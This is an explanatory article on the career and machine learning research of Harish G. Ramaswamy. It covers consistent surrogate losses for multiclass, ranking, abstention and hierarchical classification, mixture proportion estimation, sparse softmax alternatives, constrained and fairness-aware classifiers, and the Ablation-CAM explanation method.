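# Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy: career and research in machine learning

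## Doctoral research at the Indian Institute of Science, to 2015

Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy is a machine learning researcher who works on the theory of classification and on methods for making neural networks interpretable. He is an assistant professor in the Department of Data Science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) in Chennai. He publishes as Harish G. Ramaswamy, and the bibliographic listing under that name includes at least 30 papers from 2012 to 2025. IIT Madras lists him as Harish Guruprasad, and the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore lists his doctoral thesis under "Harish, Guruprasad Ramaswami".

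He took a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the College of Engineering Guindy, Anna University, and a master's in systems science and automation at IISc, according to *Harish Guruprasad*, his staff profile at IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI. He also did his PhD at IISc, under Shivani Agarwal, on a fellowship from Tata Consultancy Services. He submitted his thesis, *Design and Analysis of Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Learning Problems*, in 2015, though its catalogue record is dated 2018 (Harish, 2018).

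Agarwal co-authored all the papers discussed below. Ambuj Tewari of the University of Michigan also co-authored three of them, and Balaji Srinivasan Babu of IISc and Robert C. Williamson of the Australian National University co-authored one. The last part of the thesis deals with performance measures that no loss matrix can express, a subject Ramaswamy developed further in later years.

### Losses, surrogates and calibration

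Multiclass classification means predicting which of several labels belongs to an input, after training on labelled examples. Examples include reading handwritten digits and sorting tissue samples by type of tumour. Predictions are judged using a loss matrix, a table of penalties with a row for each true label y and a column for each possible prediction t. The entry ℓ(y,t) is the penalty for predicting t when the true label is y. The most common choice, the zero-one loss, is 1 for any wrong label and 0 for the right one. For star ratings, it makes more sense to use the distance between the predicted and true number of stars. The table can have more columns than rows, for instance when the classifier may decline to answer.

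Suppose the n labels have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for a given input. The best prediction is the t with the smallest expected loss, Σ p_y ℓ(y,t). In practice these probabilities are unknown. One alternative is to search for the classifier with the lowest total loss on the training examples, but that loss jumps between discrete values and the search is usually too hard to carry out. The standard solution is to use a surrogate loss. The model outputs a vector u of d real numbers instead of a label. Training minimises a surrogate loss ψ(y,u) that is convex in u, which a computer can do efficiently, and a decoding rule, pred(u), converts u into a prediction.

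Does a model that does well on the surrogate also do well on the loss one cares about? An algorithm is statistically consistent if its expected loss approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach as the training data grow without limit, whatever distribution the data come from. For surrogate methods this comes down to a property called calibration, which Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2016), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, studied for arbitrary loss matrices. A surrogate ψ is calibrated for a loss matrix if some decoding rule satisfies, for every probability vector p,

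inf { Σ p_y ψ(y,u) : pred(u) is not optimal for p } > inf { Σ p_y ψ(y,u) : all u }.

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound, roughly the minimum. The inequality means that any output that decodes to a wrong answer has a surrogate loss at least some fixed distance above the lowest achievable value. A model that gets close enough to that value must therefore decode correctly. Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved that convergence on the surrogate loss implies convergence on the target loss if and only if the surrogate is calibrated.

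Consistency describes a method's behavior in the limit of unlimited training data. It gives no error rate after a thousand examples, and an inconsistent method may well beat a consistent one on a small dataset. Consistency also requires training over a class of models that becomes rich enough, as the data grow, to approximate any function. If the models are all linear, for example, a calibrated surrogate can still lead to a poor classifier.

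The question was already well understood for two classes. Tewari and Bartlett (2007) had shown in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* that a consistent two-class method can become inconsistent when extended to more classes, and had given a test for consistency that applies to a broad family of multiclass methods. That line of work mostly concerned the zero-one loss. The generalisation to any loss matrix rests on the observation that one output u may minimise the surrogate for many probability vectors. If two of these vectors require different predictions, no decoding rule can be right for both, and the surrogate is not calibrated.

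### How many numbers a model must output

The convex calibration dimension of a loss matrix is the smallest number of outputs that a convex calibrated surrogate for that loss can have. This number matters because each additional output is another function to learn. *Classification Calibration Dimension for General Multiclass Losses*, a 2012 conference paper by Ramaswamy and Agarwal, introduced the idea under a slightly different name.

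The dimension is never more than n − 1, because a model can estimate the probabilities of all n labels with n − 1 numbers (the last probability follows from the others), and these probabilities determine the best prediction under any loss. For many problems, n − 1 is far too many. A second upper bound is the rank of the loss matrix, the number of linearly independent columns in it. *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices*, a 2013 conference paper by Ramaswamy, Agarwal and Tewari, turned this bound into a usable method. If the matrix has rank d, each entry can be written as ℓ(y,t) = α_y · β_t, where α_y and β_t are vectors of length d. The surrogate is the squared distance between the output u and α_y. Its expected value is smallest when u is the average of the α_y, weighted by the label probabilities, and the expected loss of predicting t is then u · β_t. The decoding rule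 picks the t that minimises this expected loss, so the model needs to estimate only d averages rather than every label probability.

The lower bound comes from counting equations. Suppose a probability vector p gives every label some chance, and an output u minimises the expected surrogate loss at p. At a minimum of a convex function the slopes must cancel, which puts d linear equations on p, and the probabilities must also add up to one. That leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which p can move, forwards or backwards, while u remains a minimiser. Calibration requires a single prediction to stay optimal along all of them. Under the zero-one loss, when all n labels are equally likely, any movement or its reverse makes any given label less likely than some other label, so predicting it is no longer optimal. No such directions can therefore exist, and d must be at least n − 1.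 The upper bound is also n − 1, so the dimension for the zero-one loss is exactly n − 1.

The number of outputs needed depends on the choice of loss. Suppose a program attaches three yes/no tags to a photograph (people, animals, outdoors), and each of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations is a label. The Hamming loss counts the wrong tags, while the zero-one loss is 1 if any tag is wrong and 0 otherwise. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's results imply that three outputs are enough for the Hamming loss but that the zero-one loss needs seven.

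This is because the expected Hamming loss is a sum over tags, so minimizing it requires only the probability of each tag, while the zero-one loss depends on the whole combination. For example, if "no tags" has probability 0.36, "all three tags" 0.31, and each of the three pairs 0.11, then each tag is present with probability 0.53. Attaching all three tags is therefore best under the Hamming loss. Attaching none is best under the zero-one loss, because "no tags" is the most probable combination. With 20 tags, the Hamming loss requires at most 20 outputs and the zero-one loss requires 1,048,575.

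The two bounds can be far apart. For star ratings with absolute distance as the loss, one output is enough for any number of stars, but the rank bound is nearly as large as the number of labels. The 2016 paper left open the problem of finding a general formula for the dimension.

### Ranking search results

The sharpest results from the dimension were for ranking. Here an input is a query with r documents, a label is a full set of relevance judgements, and a prediction is one of the r! possible orderings. Ranking methods usually learn r outputs, one score per document, and sort the documents by score.

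The usual practice is sound for precision at k, the share of relevant documents among the first k. The loss matrix has low rank, and the method of the 2013 paper reduces to fitting each document's relevance by least squares and sorting the documents. For two other popular measures, pairwise disagreement and mean average precision, the number of outputs has to grow with the square of the number of documents. Pairwise disagreement penalizes every pair of documents ranked against a stated preference, and mean average precision averages the precision at the position of each relevant document.

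| Loss | Convex calibration dimension, r documents | With 10 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | at most r | at most 10 |
| Pairwise disagreement | from r(r−1)/2 − 2 to r(r−1)/2 | 43 to 45 |
| Mean average precision | from r(r−1)/2 − 4 to r(r+1)/2 | 41 to 55 |

Other researchers had already ruled out convex surrogates that use r scores and then sort. The new bounds are stronger because they hold for every decoding rule, not just sorting.

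Learning the larger set of numbers does not solve the problem either. For pairwise disagreement, decoding means finding the ordering that best fits a set of weighted preferences. This is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues conjectured that decoding for mean average precision is just as hard. They therefore offered efficient methods with weaker guarantees. For pairwise disagreement, the method deletes the weakest preferences until no cycle (such as A over B, B over C, C over A) is left, then reads off the order. It is consistent whenever the true average preferences contain no cycle. For mean average precision, sorting by one score per document is consistent if a document's lead over a rival always outweighs whatever the rival gains from being relevant together with other documents. Practitioners cannot easily check whether a search engine's data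 meet these conditions, which concern unknown probabilities. Ramaswamy's thesis also gives an approximate form of consistency that holds for all distributions.

### Building a multiclass method from yes/no questions

Many practitioners train a set of two-class classifiers instead of using a multiclass surrogate. The one-vs-all method, for example, trains one classifier per label to separate that label from the rest, then predicts the label with the highest score. An output code is a table that specifies which labels count as positive and which as negative in each two-class problem. Ramaswamy, Srinivasan Babu, Agarwal and Williamson asked when such schemes are consistent in *On the Consistency of Output Code Based Learning Algorithms*, a paper at the 2014 Conference on Learning Theory.

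For the zero-one loss, consistency depends on the loss used to train the two-class classifiers. One-vs-all is consistent with the logistic, exponential and squared losses, because one can convert the classifiers' outputs into probabilities and pick the most probable label. It is not consistent with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, because the outputs then indicate only whether each label's probability is above or below one half. If three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, all three classifiers ideally give the same negative score, so the outputs do not identify the first label as the most probable.

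Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that a suitable output code and decoding also give a consistent method for other losses. Such a code may need a great many two-class problems, but if the training examples can have probabilities as labels instead of yes/no answers, the number of problems need not exceed the rank of the loss matrix.

### The option to abstain

The same three probabilities show why a classifier should sometimes decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5. Predicting the first label is wrong with probability 0.6, so its expected loss is 0.6, and the expected loss for either of the others is 0.7. Abstaining is therefore the best choice. In general, with these losses, the best rule is to name a label only if its probability is at least one half. In medical diagnosis, abstaining might mean ordering a more expensive test.

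This problem turned out to suit a surrogate that fails on the ordinary one. The Crammer-Singer surrogate, a multiclass version of the hinge loss, gives each label a score and charges

ψ(y,u) = max(0, 1 + (highest score among the other labels) − u_y).

The loss is zero when the true label's score exceeds every other label's score by at least 1. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, computed the expected loss for two kinds of output. If one label has score 1 and the rest have 0, the expected loss is 2(1 − p), where p is that label's probability. If all scores are 0, it is 1. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, scoring the first label 1 and the others 0 gives an expected loss of 1.2, while the all-zero output gives 1, the lowest possible for these probabilities.

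All-zero scores are useless for the zero-one loss because they also minimise the surrogate loss when the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The right answer there is the second label, but a decoding rule cannot tell the two cases apart. With an abstain option, the right answer in both cases is to abstain. If one label has probability 0.6, backing it gives an expected surrogate loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for all-zero scores, so one label clearly leads. The decoding rule can therefore be changed to predict the top label only if its score leads the runner-up's by more than a threshold, such as one half, and to abstain otherwise. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that with this threshold the classifier's excess loss, compared with the best possible classifier, is no larger than its excess surrogate loss. One-vs-all with the hinge loss also becomes consistent if it abstains whenever no score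 is high enough.

They also built a surrogate that needs only about log₂ n outputs for n labels. Each label has a binary code. The sign of each output gives one bit of the code, and the classifier abstains if any output is too close to zero. Eight labels need three outputs, compared with seven for the zero-one loss without abstaining. On a dataset of forest cover types with seven classes, this method took 6,786 seconds to train and predict, compared with 23,709 for one-vs-all and 47,974 for Crammer-Singer. When each method abstained on 20% of cases, the error rate was 20.4% for this method, 19.3% for one-vs-all and 23.6% for Crammer-Singer.

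Those runs used flexible, non-linear models. With linear models the log₂ n surrogate did badly, because so few linear functions cannot represent the necessary boundaries. The surrogate is still calibrated, so this result shows that consistency does not guarantee good performance with a restricted class of models. The theory covers only abstention costs up to one half, and the paper suggests that higher costs make the problem fundamentally harder.

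### Labels arranged in a tree

Labels often form a hierarchy, as topics or patent classes do, and a loss should then penalize a prediction close to the true label less than a distant one. A natural loss is the number of steps in the tree between the predicted and the true label. In *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification*, Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) found that the best prediction under this loss is the deepest node that, together with its descendants, has more than half of the probability. The same rule holds when steps in the tree have different lengths.

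Suppose a tree divides "animal" into "cat" and "dog", with breeds below each. If a photograph shows a Persian with probability 0.4, a Siamese with probability 0.3 and a beagle with probability 0.3, no breed reaches one half, but the cats together have 0.7. The best answer is "cat", which has an expected distance of 1.6 steps from the true breed, compared with 1.8 for "Persian" and 2 for "animal".

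Deciding whether any node at a given depth has more than half of the probability is the abstain problem, so the method trains one abstaining classifier for each level of the tree, merging all nodes below that level into their ancestors. It starts at the deepest level, moves up whenever the classifier abstains, and returns the root if every classifier abstains. Bounding the error at each level also bounds it for the whole tree, so any surrogate calibrated for abstaining yields a consistent hierarchical method. OvA-Cascade, the version built on one-vs-all, needs only standard software for two-class support vector machines.

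On a collection of web pages with 17,222 labels, OvA-Cascade had an average tree distance of 3.12, against 3.96 for plain one-vs-all, which ignores the hierarchy. Training took 59 hours instead of 36. Another method also derived from the new rule, which estimates branch probabilities directly, scored 3.16 and took 146 hours. Two established methods for hierarchies ran out of memory on the larger datasets. On the two smaller ones, they came close to OvA-Cascade or fell somewhat behind. On medical X-ray images, for example, they scored 0.98 and 1.00 against its 0.95. All of these experiments used linear models, which the consistency theorem does not cover, so the case for the method's accuracy rests on the measurements. Ramaswamy and colleagues in effect acknowledged this limit of the theorem when they wrote that the algorithms would be consistent with an appropriate class of functions.

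## Michigan, IBM Research and the first years at IIT Madras, 2015 to 2020

After his PhD, Ramaswamy had "short stints" at the University of Michigan and at IBM Research in Bangalore, according to IIT Madras's notice of 12 October 2017, *Dr. Harish Guruprasad joined the CSE Department Faculty*. A 2016 paper lists his affiliations as IBM Research and IISc, so he was probably at Michigan first. He became an assistant professor in IIT Madras's Department of Computer Science and Engineering in October 2017. His entry in Vidwan, an Indian directory of researchers, also gives that date (*Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy*).

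At IIT Madras he has worked in a machine learning theory group called MALT alongside Arun Rajkumar, who works largely on ranking from pairwise comparisons. The group's website, MALTLab, lists papers by each of them from 2018 to 2022, but none they wrote together. Ramaswamy's include a 2019 paper with Siddhartha Arora and Mitesh Khapra on knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. A 2020 paper with Mingyan Zhang and Shivani Agarwal extends the calibrated surrogates of his doctoral work to the F-measure, a common score for problems with several labels per example.

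Ramaswamy wrote a paper with colleagues at Michigan and another with colleagues at IBM, but his listed affiliation had changed by the time each came out.

### Estimating the share of one group in a mixture

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, took up a problem that arises when labels are missing. Clayton Scott, like Tewari, worked at Michigan. Imagine a hospital with the records of some patients known to have a disease, and a larger set of records that nobody has checked. Some of the unchecked people have the disease too, but how many? If the known patients are typical of all patients, the unchecked records follow a mixture

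F = (1 − κ)G + κH,

where H is the distribution of patients, G is the distribution of healthy people, and κ is the share to estimate. The hospital has samples from F and H but none from G. Knowing κ helps it train a classifier without a single confirmed healthy record. Solving two such problems also gives the error rates needed to correct for randomly mislabelled training data.

In general the question has no unique answer, because the healthy group could contain people who look exactly like patients. One solution is to assume that some patients show a sign that healthy people never do. If 40% of known patients and 10% of unchecked people show it, κ must be 0.10/0.40, or 25%. But nobody knows in advance which sign to use. Earlier methods that were proven correct searched so many candidates that they were impractical for data with many features. Faster methods usually began by estimating a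 probability for every record, which Ramaswamy and colleagues considered "too roundabout" a way to find a single number.

Their own method uses subtraction, rearranging the formula to G = aF − (a − 1)H, where a = 1/(1 − κ), or 4/3 in the example. If a is too large, the subtraction removes more patients than the mixture contains. The share of people with the telltale sign, 0.1a − 0.4(a − 1), is zero at a = 4/3 and negative for any larger a, which is impossible for a real distribution.

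The method detects this without knowing the sign by using a kernel, a measure of similarity that maps data points into a high-dimensional space. It represents each distribution by the average of its mapped points and computes the distance from aF − (a − 1)H to the nearest genuine distribution. That distance is zero up to the correct a and grows beyond it. Real samples blur the bend in the distance curve, so the algorithm uses binary search to find where the curve's slope passes a threshold. Each step needs only a standard quadratic optimisation.

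Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that, under a condition similar to the existence of a telltale sign, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size, so four times as much data halves the error bound. To their knowledge, no earlier efficient algorithm for the problem had a proven rate. The proof assumes a threshold that depends on unknown quantities, but the experiments used rules of thumb instead. With samples of 400 to 3,200 points, the method matched or beat three earlier methods on five of six standard datasets. The exception was a dataset of mushrooms.

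### Probabilities that can be exactly zero

Neural networks often have to turn a list of scores into probabilities, for example to choose among labels or to set how much weight ("attention") each word of the source sentence gets in a translation system. The usual tool is softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so even irrelevant words get some weight.

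With Khapra and four IBM researchers, Ramaswamy studied functions that do give zeros and let the user control how many. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed choosing the probability vector p that minimises

‖p − z‖² − λ‖p‖²,

where z is the list of scores and λ is a number below 1. The first term keeps p close to the scores. When λ is positive, the second term rewards vectors that concentrate on a few entries. Setting λ = 0 gives sparsemax, an earlier method, and any other value amounts to dividing the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, the results are:

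| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| λ = −1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| λ = 0 (sparsemax) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| λ = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A second proposal, sparsehourglass, addresses a different weakness. Sparsemax depends only on the differences between scores, so it returns (0, 1) for the scores 0 and 1 and also for 100 and 101, although the second pair is almost equal in relative terms. Sparsehourglass has a parameter q that sets how much the ratio matters. With q = 1, it returns (0, 1) for the first pair but about (0.49, 0.51) for the second.

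The gains were modest and uneven. In French-to-English translation, the λ method scored 37.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, against 36.38 for softmax and 36.73 for sparsemax. From English to French, it scored 35.78, slightly below softmax's 36.00. It summarised news sentences better than softmax on most measures. Laha and colleagues described the sparser attention maps as more interpretable, but they measured only how few words received weight and did not test whether people understood the model better. Later work on the same problem, *r-softmax* (2023), proposes setting the rate of sparsity directly and reports that sparsemax usually performs worse than softmax.

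### Measures that depend on the whole confusion matrix

Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. On data split 90 to 10, a classifier that always predicts the majority class is 90% accurate but never finds a minority case. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the recalls, where a class's recall is the share of its examples that the classifier gets right. This classifier has recalls of 100% and 0%, so its G-mean is zero. A classifier with 80% recall on both classes has a lower accuracy, 80%, but a G-mean of 0.8.

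A loss matrix scores each example separately, so it cannot express the G-mean. Its expected loss is a weighted sum of the entries of the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true label receives each predicted label. In the G-mean, the value of one more correct prediction depends on the classifier's other predictions. Ramaswamy set out an approach to such measures in a January 2015 preprint, *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015). In the conference version later that year, *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Performance Measures*, Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2015) reported that their algorithms ran orders of magnitude faster than SVMperf, an established method, on multiclass problems. Harikrishna Narasimhan, who later worked at Google Research, became Ramaswamy's main collaborator on the subject.

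They started from the fact that, under mild conditions, the best classifier for a measure like the G-mean is also the best classifier for some loss matrix, but the right matrix depends on the data. With two classes, one can try many thresholds, but with n classes the matrix may have n² entries to search over, which quickly becomes infeasible as n grows.

The Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956, finds the loss for each kind of error step by step. On the same 90/10 data, a classifier with a recall of 80% on the majority class and 40% on the minority has a G-mean of 0.57. The method first calculates how much a small change in each entry of the confusion matrix would improve the G-mean. These values form a loss matrix, in which missing a minority example carries 18 times the loss of missing a majority one. The minority class is nine times rarer, and the loss doubles because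 its recall is half as high.

The method then solves an ordinary cost-weighted classification problem. With these costs, the best rule is to predict the minority whenever its estimated probability exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. This may overshoot. For example, the new classifier might have recalls of 30% and 100%, for a G-mean of 0.55, which is worse than before. The method therefore mixes the new classifier with the previous one at random instead of replacing it. In the third round, the new classifier gets a weight of one half, so the mixture has recalls of 55% and 70% and a G-mean of 0.62, better than either classifier alone. The method then computes new costs from the mixture's confusion matrix and repeats. In round t, the newest classifier gets a weight of 2/(t + 1).

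Mixing also explains why the method works. Any average of two achievable confusion matrices is itself achievable, by tossing a coin between the two classifiers, so the achievable matrices form a convex set with no gaps or dents in which the search could get stuck. Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, gave a guarantee that, after T rounds, has roughly the form

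excess loss ≤ constant × (1/T + error in the estimated class probabilities + sampling error).

More rounds reduce only the first term, so the method is consistent only if the probability estimates converge to the true probabilities. The measure must also be smooth and convex, like the loss based on the H-mean, the harmonic mean of the recalls. The G-mean is less smooth because its slope grows without limit as a recall approaches zero. The paper presents three other algorithms for measures outside this class, including a binary search for ratios such as the F-measure.

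The table gives the H-mean loss (one minus the H-mean, so lower is better) on five datasets. "Most probable" picks the most likely label, and "balanced" first divides each probability by the frequency of its class. TFCO is a software library that trains a classifier directly on approximations of the measure.

| Dataset | Classes | Most probable | Balanced | TFCO | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
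| Abalone | 12 | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.824 | 0.816 |
| PageBlocks | 5 | 0.416 | 0.130 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| MACHO (celestial objects) | 8 | 0.210 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.124 |
| SatImage | 6 | 0.279 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
| CovType (forest cover) | 7 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.469 | 0.463 |

A loss of 1 means the classifier missed at least one class entirely. Much of the improvement comes from the simple balancing step. Frank-Wolfe lowers the loss by a further 0.01 or less on three of the datasets, and by more on Abalone and CovType.

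These experiments estimated the probabilities once, with a linear model, and then adjusted only the costs. Training a new weighted classifier each round reduced the loss on PageBlocks from 0.130 to 0.084 in a 20-round comparison, but on MACHO it overfitted and the loss rose from 0.125 to 0.245.

### Adding constraints, including fairness

People often want a classifier to do well on one measure while keeping others within limits. Many fairness rules set such limits on the differences between groups' confusion matrices. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group, and equal opportunity requires the same recall on the positive class.

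With Shiv Kumar Tavker, then a student at IIT Madras, Ramaswamy and Narasimhan found a faster way to handle such limits, published as *Consistent Plug-in Classifiers for Complex Objectives and Constraints* (Tavker et al., 2020). Their method separates the confusion matrices that some classifier can achieve from those that satisfy the constraints. Only the first set depends on the data. The algorithm keeps one matrix from each set and improves both in every round. It updates the achievable matrix by solving a cost-weighted classification problem, as before, and the other by solving a convex optimisation problem that needs no data. A penalty on the difference between the two matrices pulls them together until the classifier comes close to satisfying the constraints.

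The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² classification steps to get within ε of the best permitted result, compared with 1/ε³ for a method Narasimhan published in 2018. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 steps rather than a million for ε = 0.01. In practice, it often needed only about a hundred steps to satisfy the constraint on the training data, though the older method converged faster on one of the five datasets.

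The datasets covered reoffending, crime rates, bar exam results, income and credit card default. In one test, the goal was to minimise the Q-mean loss, the root mean square of the classes' error rates, while keeping the demographic parity gap to at most 0.05. On the bar exam data, ignoring the constraint gave a loss of 0.21 but exceeded the permitted gap by 0.25. The new method had a loss of 0.25 and an excess of 0.02, while Narasimhan's 2018 method had a loss of 0.35 and an excess of 0.16. On the income data, the new method reduced the excess from 0.05 to zero without increasing the loss of 0.18. The 2018 method did better on the bar exam data when the test used the G-mean loss and an equal opportunity constraint. It had a loss of 0.23 and no violation, compared with a loss of 0.26 and an excess of 0.03 for the new method.

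These guarantees concern rates across a population, and Tavker and colleagues acknowledged a small chance that a classifier would break the constraint on new data. The method applies different costs to different groups, so it requires each person's group as an input when making a prediction. Because the final classifier is a random mixture, two people with identical records can get different decisions. Tavker and colleagues noted that this raises ethical questions and pointed to existing ways of replacing the mixture with a similar non-random classifier.

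Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2024) published the full 81-page account in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, with constrained versions of all four algorithms. *Consistent algorithms for multi-label classification with macro-at-k metrics* (Schultheis, Kotlowski and colleagues, 2024) built on the approach for systems that must choose exactly k labels for each item.

The journal paper also used constraints to deal with bad labels. The experiment used a set of photographs in ten classes, five of them rare, with random labels on the training images of one class. A network trained in the usual way misclassified 33.2% of correctly labelled test images. Requiring it to predict each class about as often as that class occurs cut the error to 19.6%, close to the 17.9% of a method designed for noisy labels. The constraint works only if one knows the true class proportions in advance.

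## Explaining image classifiers and attention models, 2020 to 2023

By 2020 Ramaswamy was also working on how to tell which part of an input a neural network relies on. A neural network processes its input through many layers of simple calculations, often using millions of numbers adjusted during training. The output alone does not show which features of the input mattered. Post-hoc explanations are attempts to identify those features after training, without changing the model. Ramaswamy first worked on such explanations for image classifiers, then on networks with attention, which weight the parts of their input as they run.

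### Grad-CAM and saturated networks

A convolutional neural network, long the standard image classifier, slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. In a network that recognises dogs, one map might respond to ears and another to fur. VGG-16, a widely used network, has 512 maps in its last convolutional layer, and later layers turn them into a score for each class.

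Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, combines these maps into a heat map. For each feature map, it calculates the gradient of the class score, meaning how fast the score would change if the map's values rose slightly. It then averages the gradient over the grid to get the map's weight. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero.

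Gradients can mislead when a network is saturated, because they measure only the effect of very small changes. Suppose three maps contribute 5, 3 and 4 points of evidence for "dog", a total of 12, but the score cannot go above 10. A slight change in any map leaves the score at 10, so all three gradients are zero and the heat map is blank, even though these maps hold all the evidence for a dog. Real networks level off more gradually, so their gradients become small and misleading instead of exactly zero.

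### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, replaced the gradient with a direct test. Saurabh Desai worked at IIT Madras's Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI, of which Ramaswamy was also a member. Their method first runs the network on the image and records the class score y. It then sets every value in one feature map to zero, runs the remaining layers again and records the new score yₖ. It restores that map and repeats the test for the next one. The weight of map k is the fraction of the score lost without it:

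wₖ = (y − yₖ) / y.

As in Grad-CAM, the heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero.

In the example above, removing the first map lowers the score from 10 to 7, so the map's weight is 0.3. Removing only the second lowers the score to 9, and removing only the third lowers it to 8, so their weights are 0.1 and 0.2. If the three maps have values of 2, 0 and 1 at the dog's ear, the heat map's value there is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. On the grass, where the second map has a value of 1 and the others are 0, the heat map's value is 0.1.

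Removing one map at a time can also give misleading weights. If the score is 10 with two maps present and stays at 10 when either one is removed, both get a weight of zero, even if removing both would lower the score.

To compare the methods, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) kept only the pixels that each heat map ranked highest and measured how much the network's confidence in the class fell. A smaller fall suggests that the heat map highlighted more of what the network used. The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Its last column gives the share of images on which each method had the smaller fall.

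| Network | Pixels kept | Average fall, Ablation-CAM | Average fall, Grad-CAM | Better on (Ablation-CAM / Grad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% | 49% / 33% |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.5% | 40.3% | 51% / 30% |
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.4% | 80.7% | 56% / 35% |
| AlexNet | 50% | 76.6% | 80.4% | 57% / 33% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% | 40% / 35% |

Ablation-CAM was better throughout, but by a modest margin. Desai and Ramaswamy expected the near-tie on ResNet-50 because that network has no stack of fully connected layers after its last feature maps. Its score is therefore close to a weighted sum of those maps, and saturation hardly arises. The gap was larger against Grad-CAM++, a later gradient method. When only 20% of the pixels were kept, VGG-16's confidence fell by 61.3% with Grad-CAM++ and 41.5% with Ablation-CAM. Grad-CAM++ had beaten Grad-CAM in the paper that introduced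 it, but Desai and Ramaswamy pointed out that the maps in that comparison covered different numbers of pixels, which favours whichever method marks the larger area.

The AlexNet figures are harder to interpret. Confidence fell by about three quarters even when half of the image remained, which Desai and Ramaswamy attributed to that network's weaker generalisation. Some of the fall may also have occurred because a photograph with large parts missing is unlike anything in the training data. Desai and Ramaswamy reported that subjective evaluations also favoured Ablation-CAM over Grad-CAM.

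The paper won a best paper award at the 2020 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV), according to the IIT Madras department notice *Dr Harish G Ramaswamy receives Best Paper Award at WACV 2020* (2020). WACV may have given more than one that year, since UMIACS's *UMD Team Wins Best Paper Award at WACV 2020* (2020) reports a best paper award for a University of Maryland paper on helping blind people photograph objects.

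Ablation-CAM's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while Ablation-CAM needs a forward pass for every feature map, or 512 for VGG-16. The library *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, on PyPI, speeds this up by testing many maps at once. The default in Hugging Face's copy of the code, *ablation_cam.py*, is 32 at a time, which turns 512 passes into 16 batches. Users can also test only some of the maps and give the rest a weight of zero, an option marked experimental in the code.

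Later variants of Ablation-CAM changed what the method removes. *Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) saved time by removing maps in groups. In *Pixel Ablation-CAM*, Samanta, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) considered whole maps too coarse to use as the unit of removal. Their method sets all the maps to zero at one grid location, measures the fall in the score, and moves to the next location, so a 14 × 14 grid needs 196 passes. Samanta and colleagues judged the resulting heat maps more precise than those of Ablation-CAM.

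### Heat maps and trust

In January 2021 the Robert Bosch Centre published an article about the method, *Ablation-CAM: Making AI trustworthy*. It lists Desai and Ramaswamy at the top but refers to both in the third person, so the wording outside the quotations may not be theirs. Ramaswamy said that neural networks predict very well but act as an "opaque black box", and that it is difficult to extract "nuggets of wisdom as well as indications of failure" from them. He described Ablation-CAM as a visualisation technique "robust to local irregularities and saturations in the neural network".

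The article goes much further. It opens with the question of whether people can trust machines to drive them or operate on them, and describes the method as making image recognition more explainable "and hence the results more trustworthy". Ramakrishna Vedantam, a co-author of Grad-CAM then at Facebook, was more measured, telling the centre that the results "appear promising" and that the method seemed to outperform Grad-CAM in a number of relevant experiments.

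A heat map can support only a small part of the article's claim. If a classifier labels an image "wolf" and the map highlights the snow behind the animal, the user has found one of the signs of failure Ramaswamy identifies. If the map highlights the animal's head, the user still does not know whether the network used the shape of the ears or the texture of the fur, or whether the label is correct.

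In one test, Desai and Ramaswamy made tiny changes to a photograph of a boxer dog, which cut VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" from 42% to 0.02%. The Ablation-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They presented this as robustness to adversarial noise, and it is useful for finding the dog. But a user who saw only the heat map could not have told that the network no longer recognised the breed.

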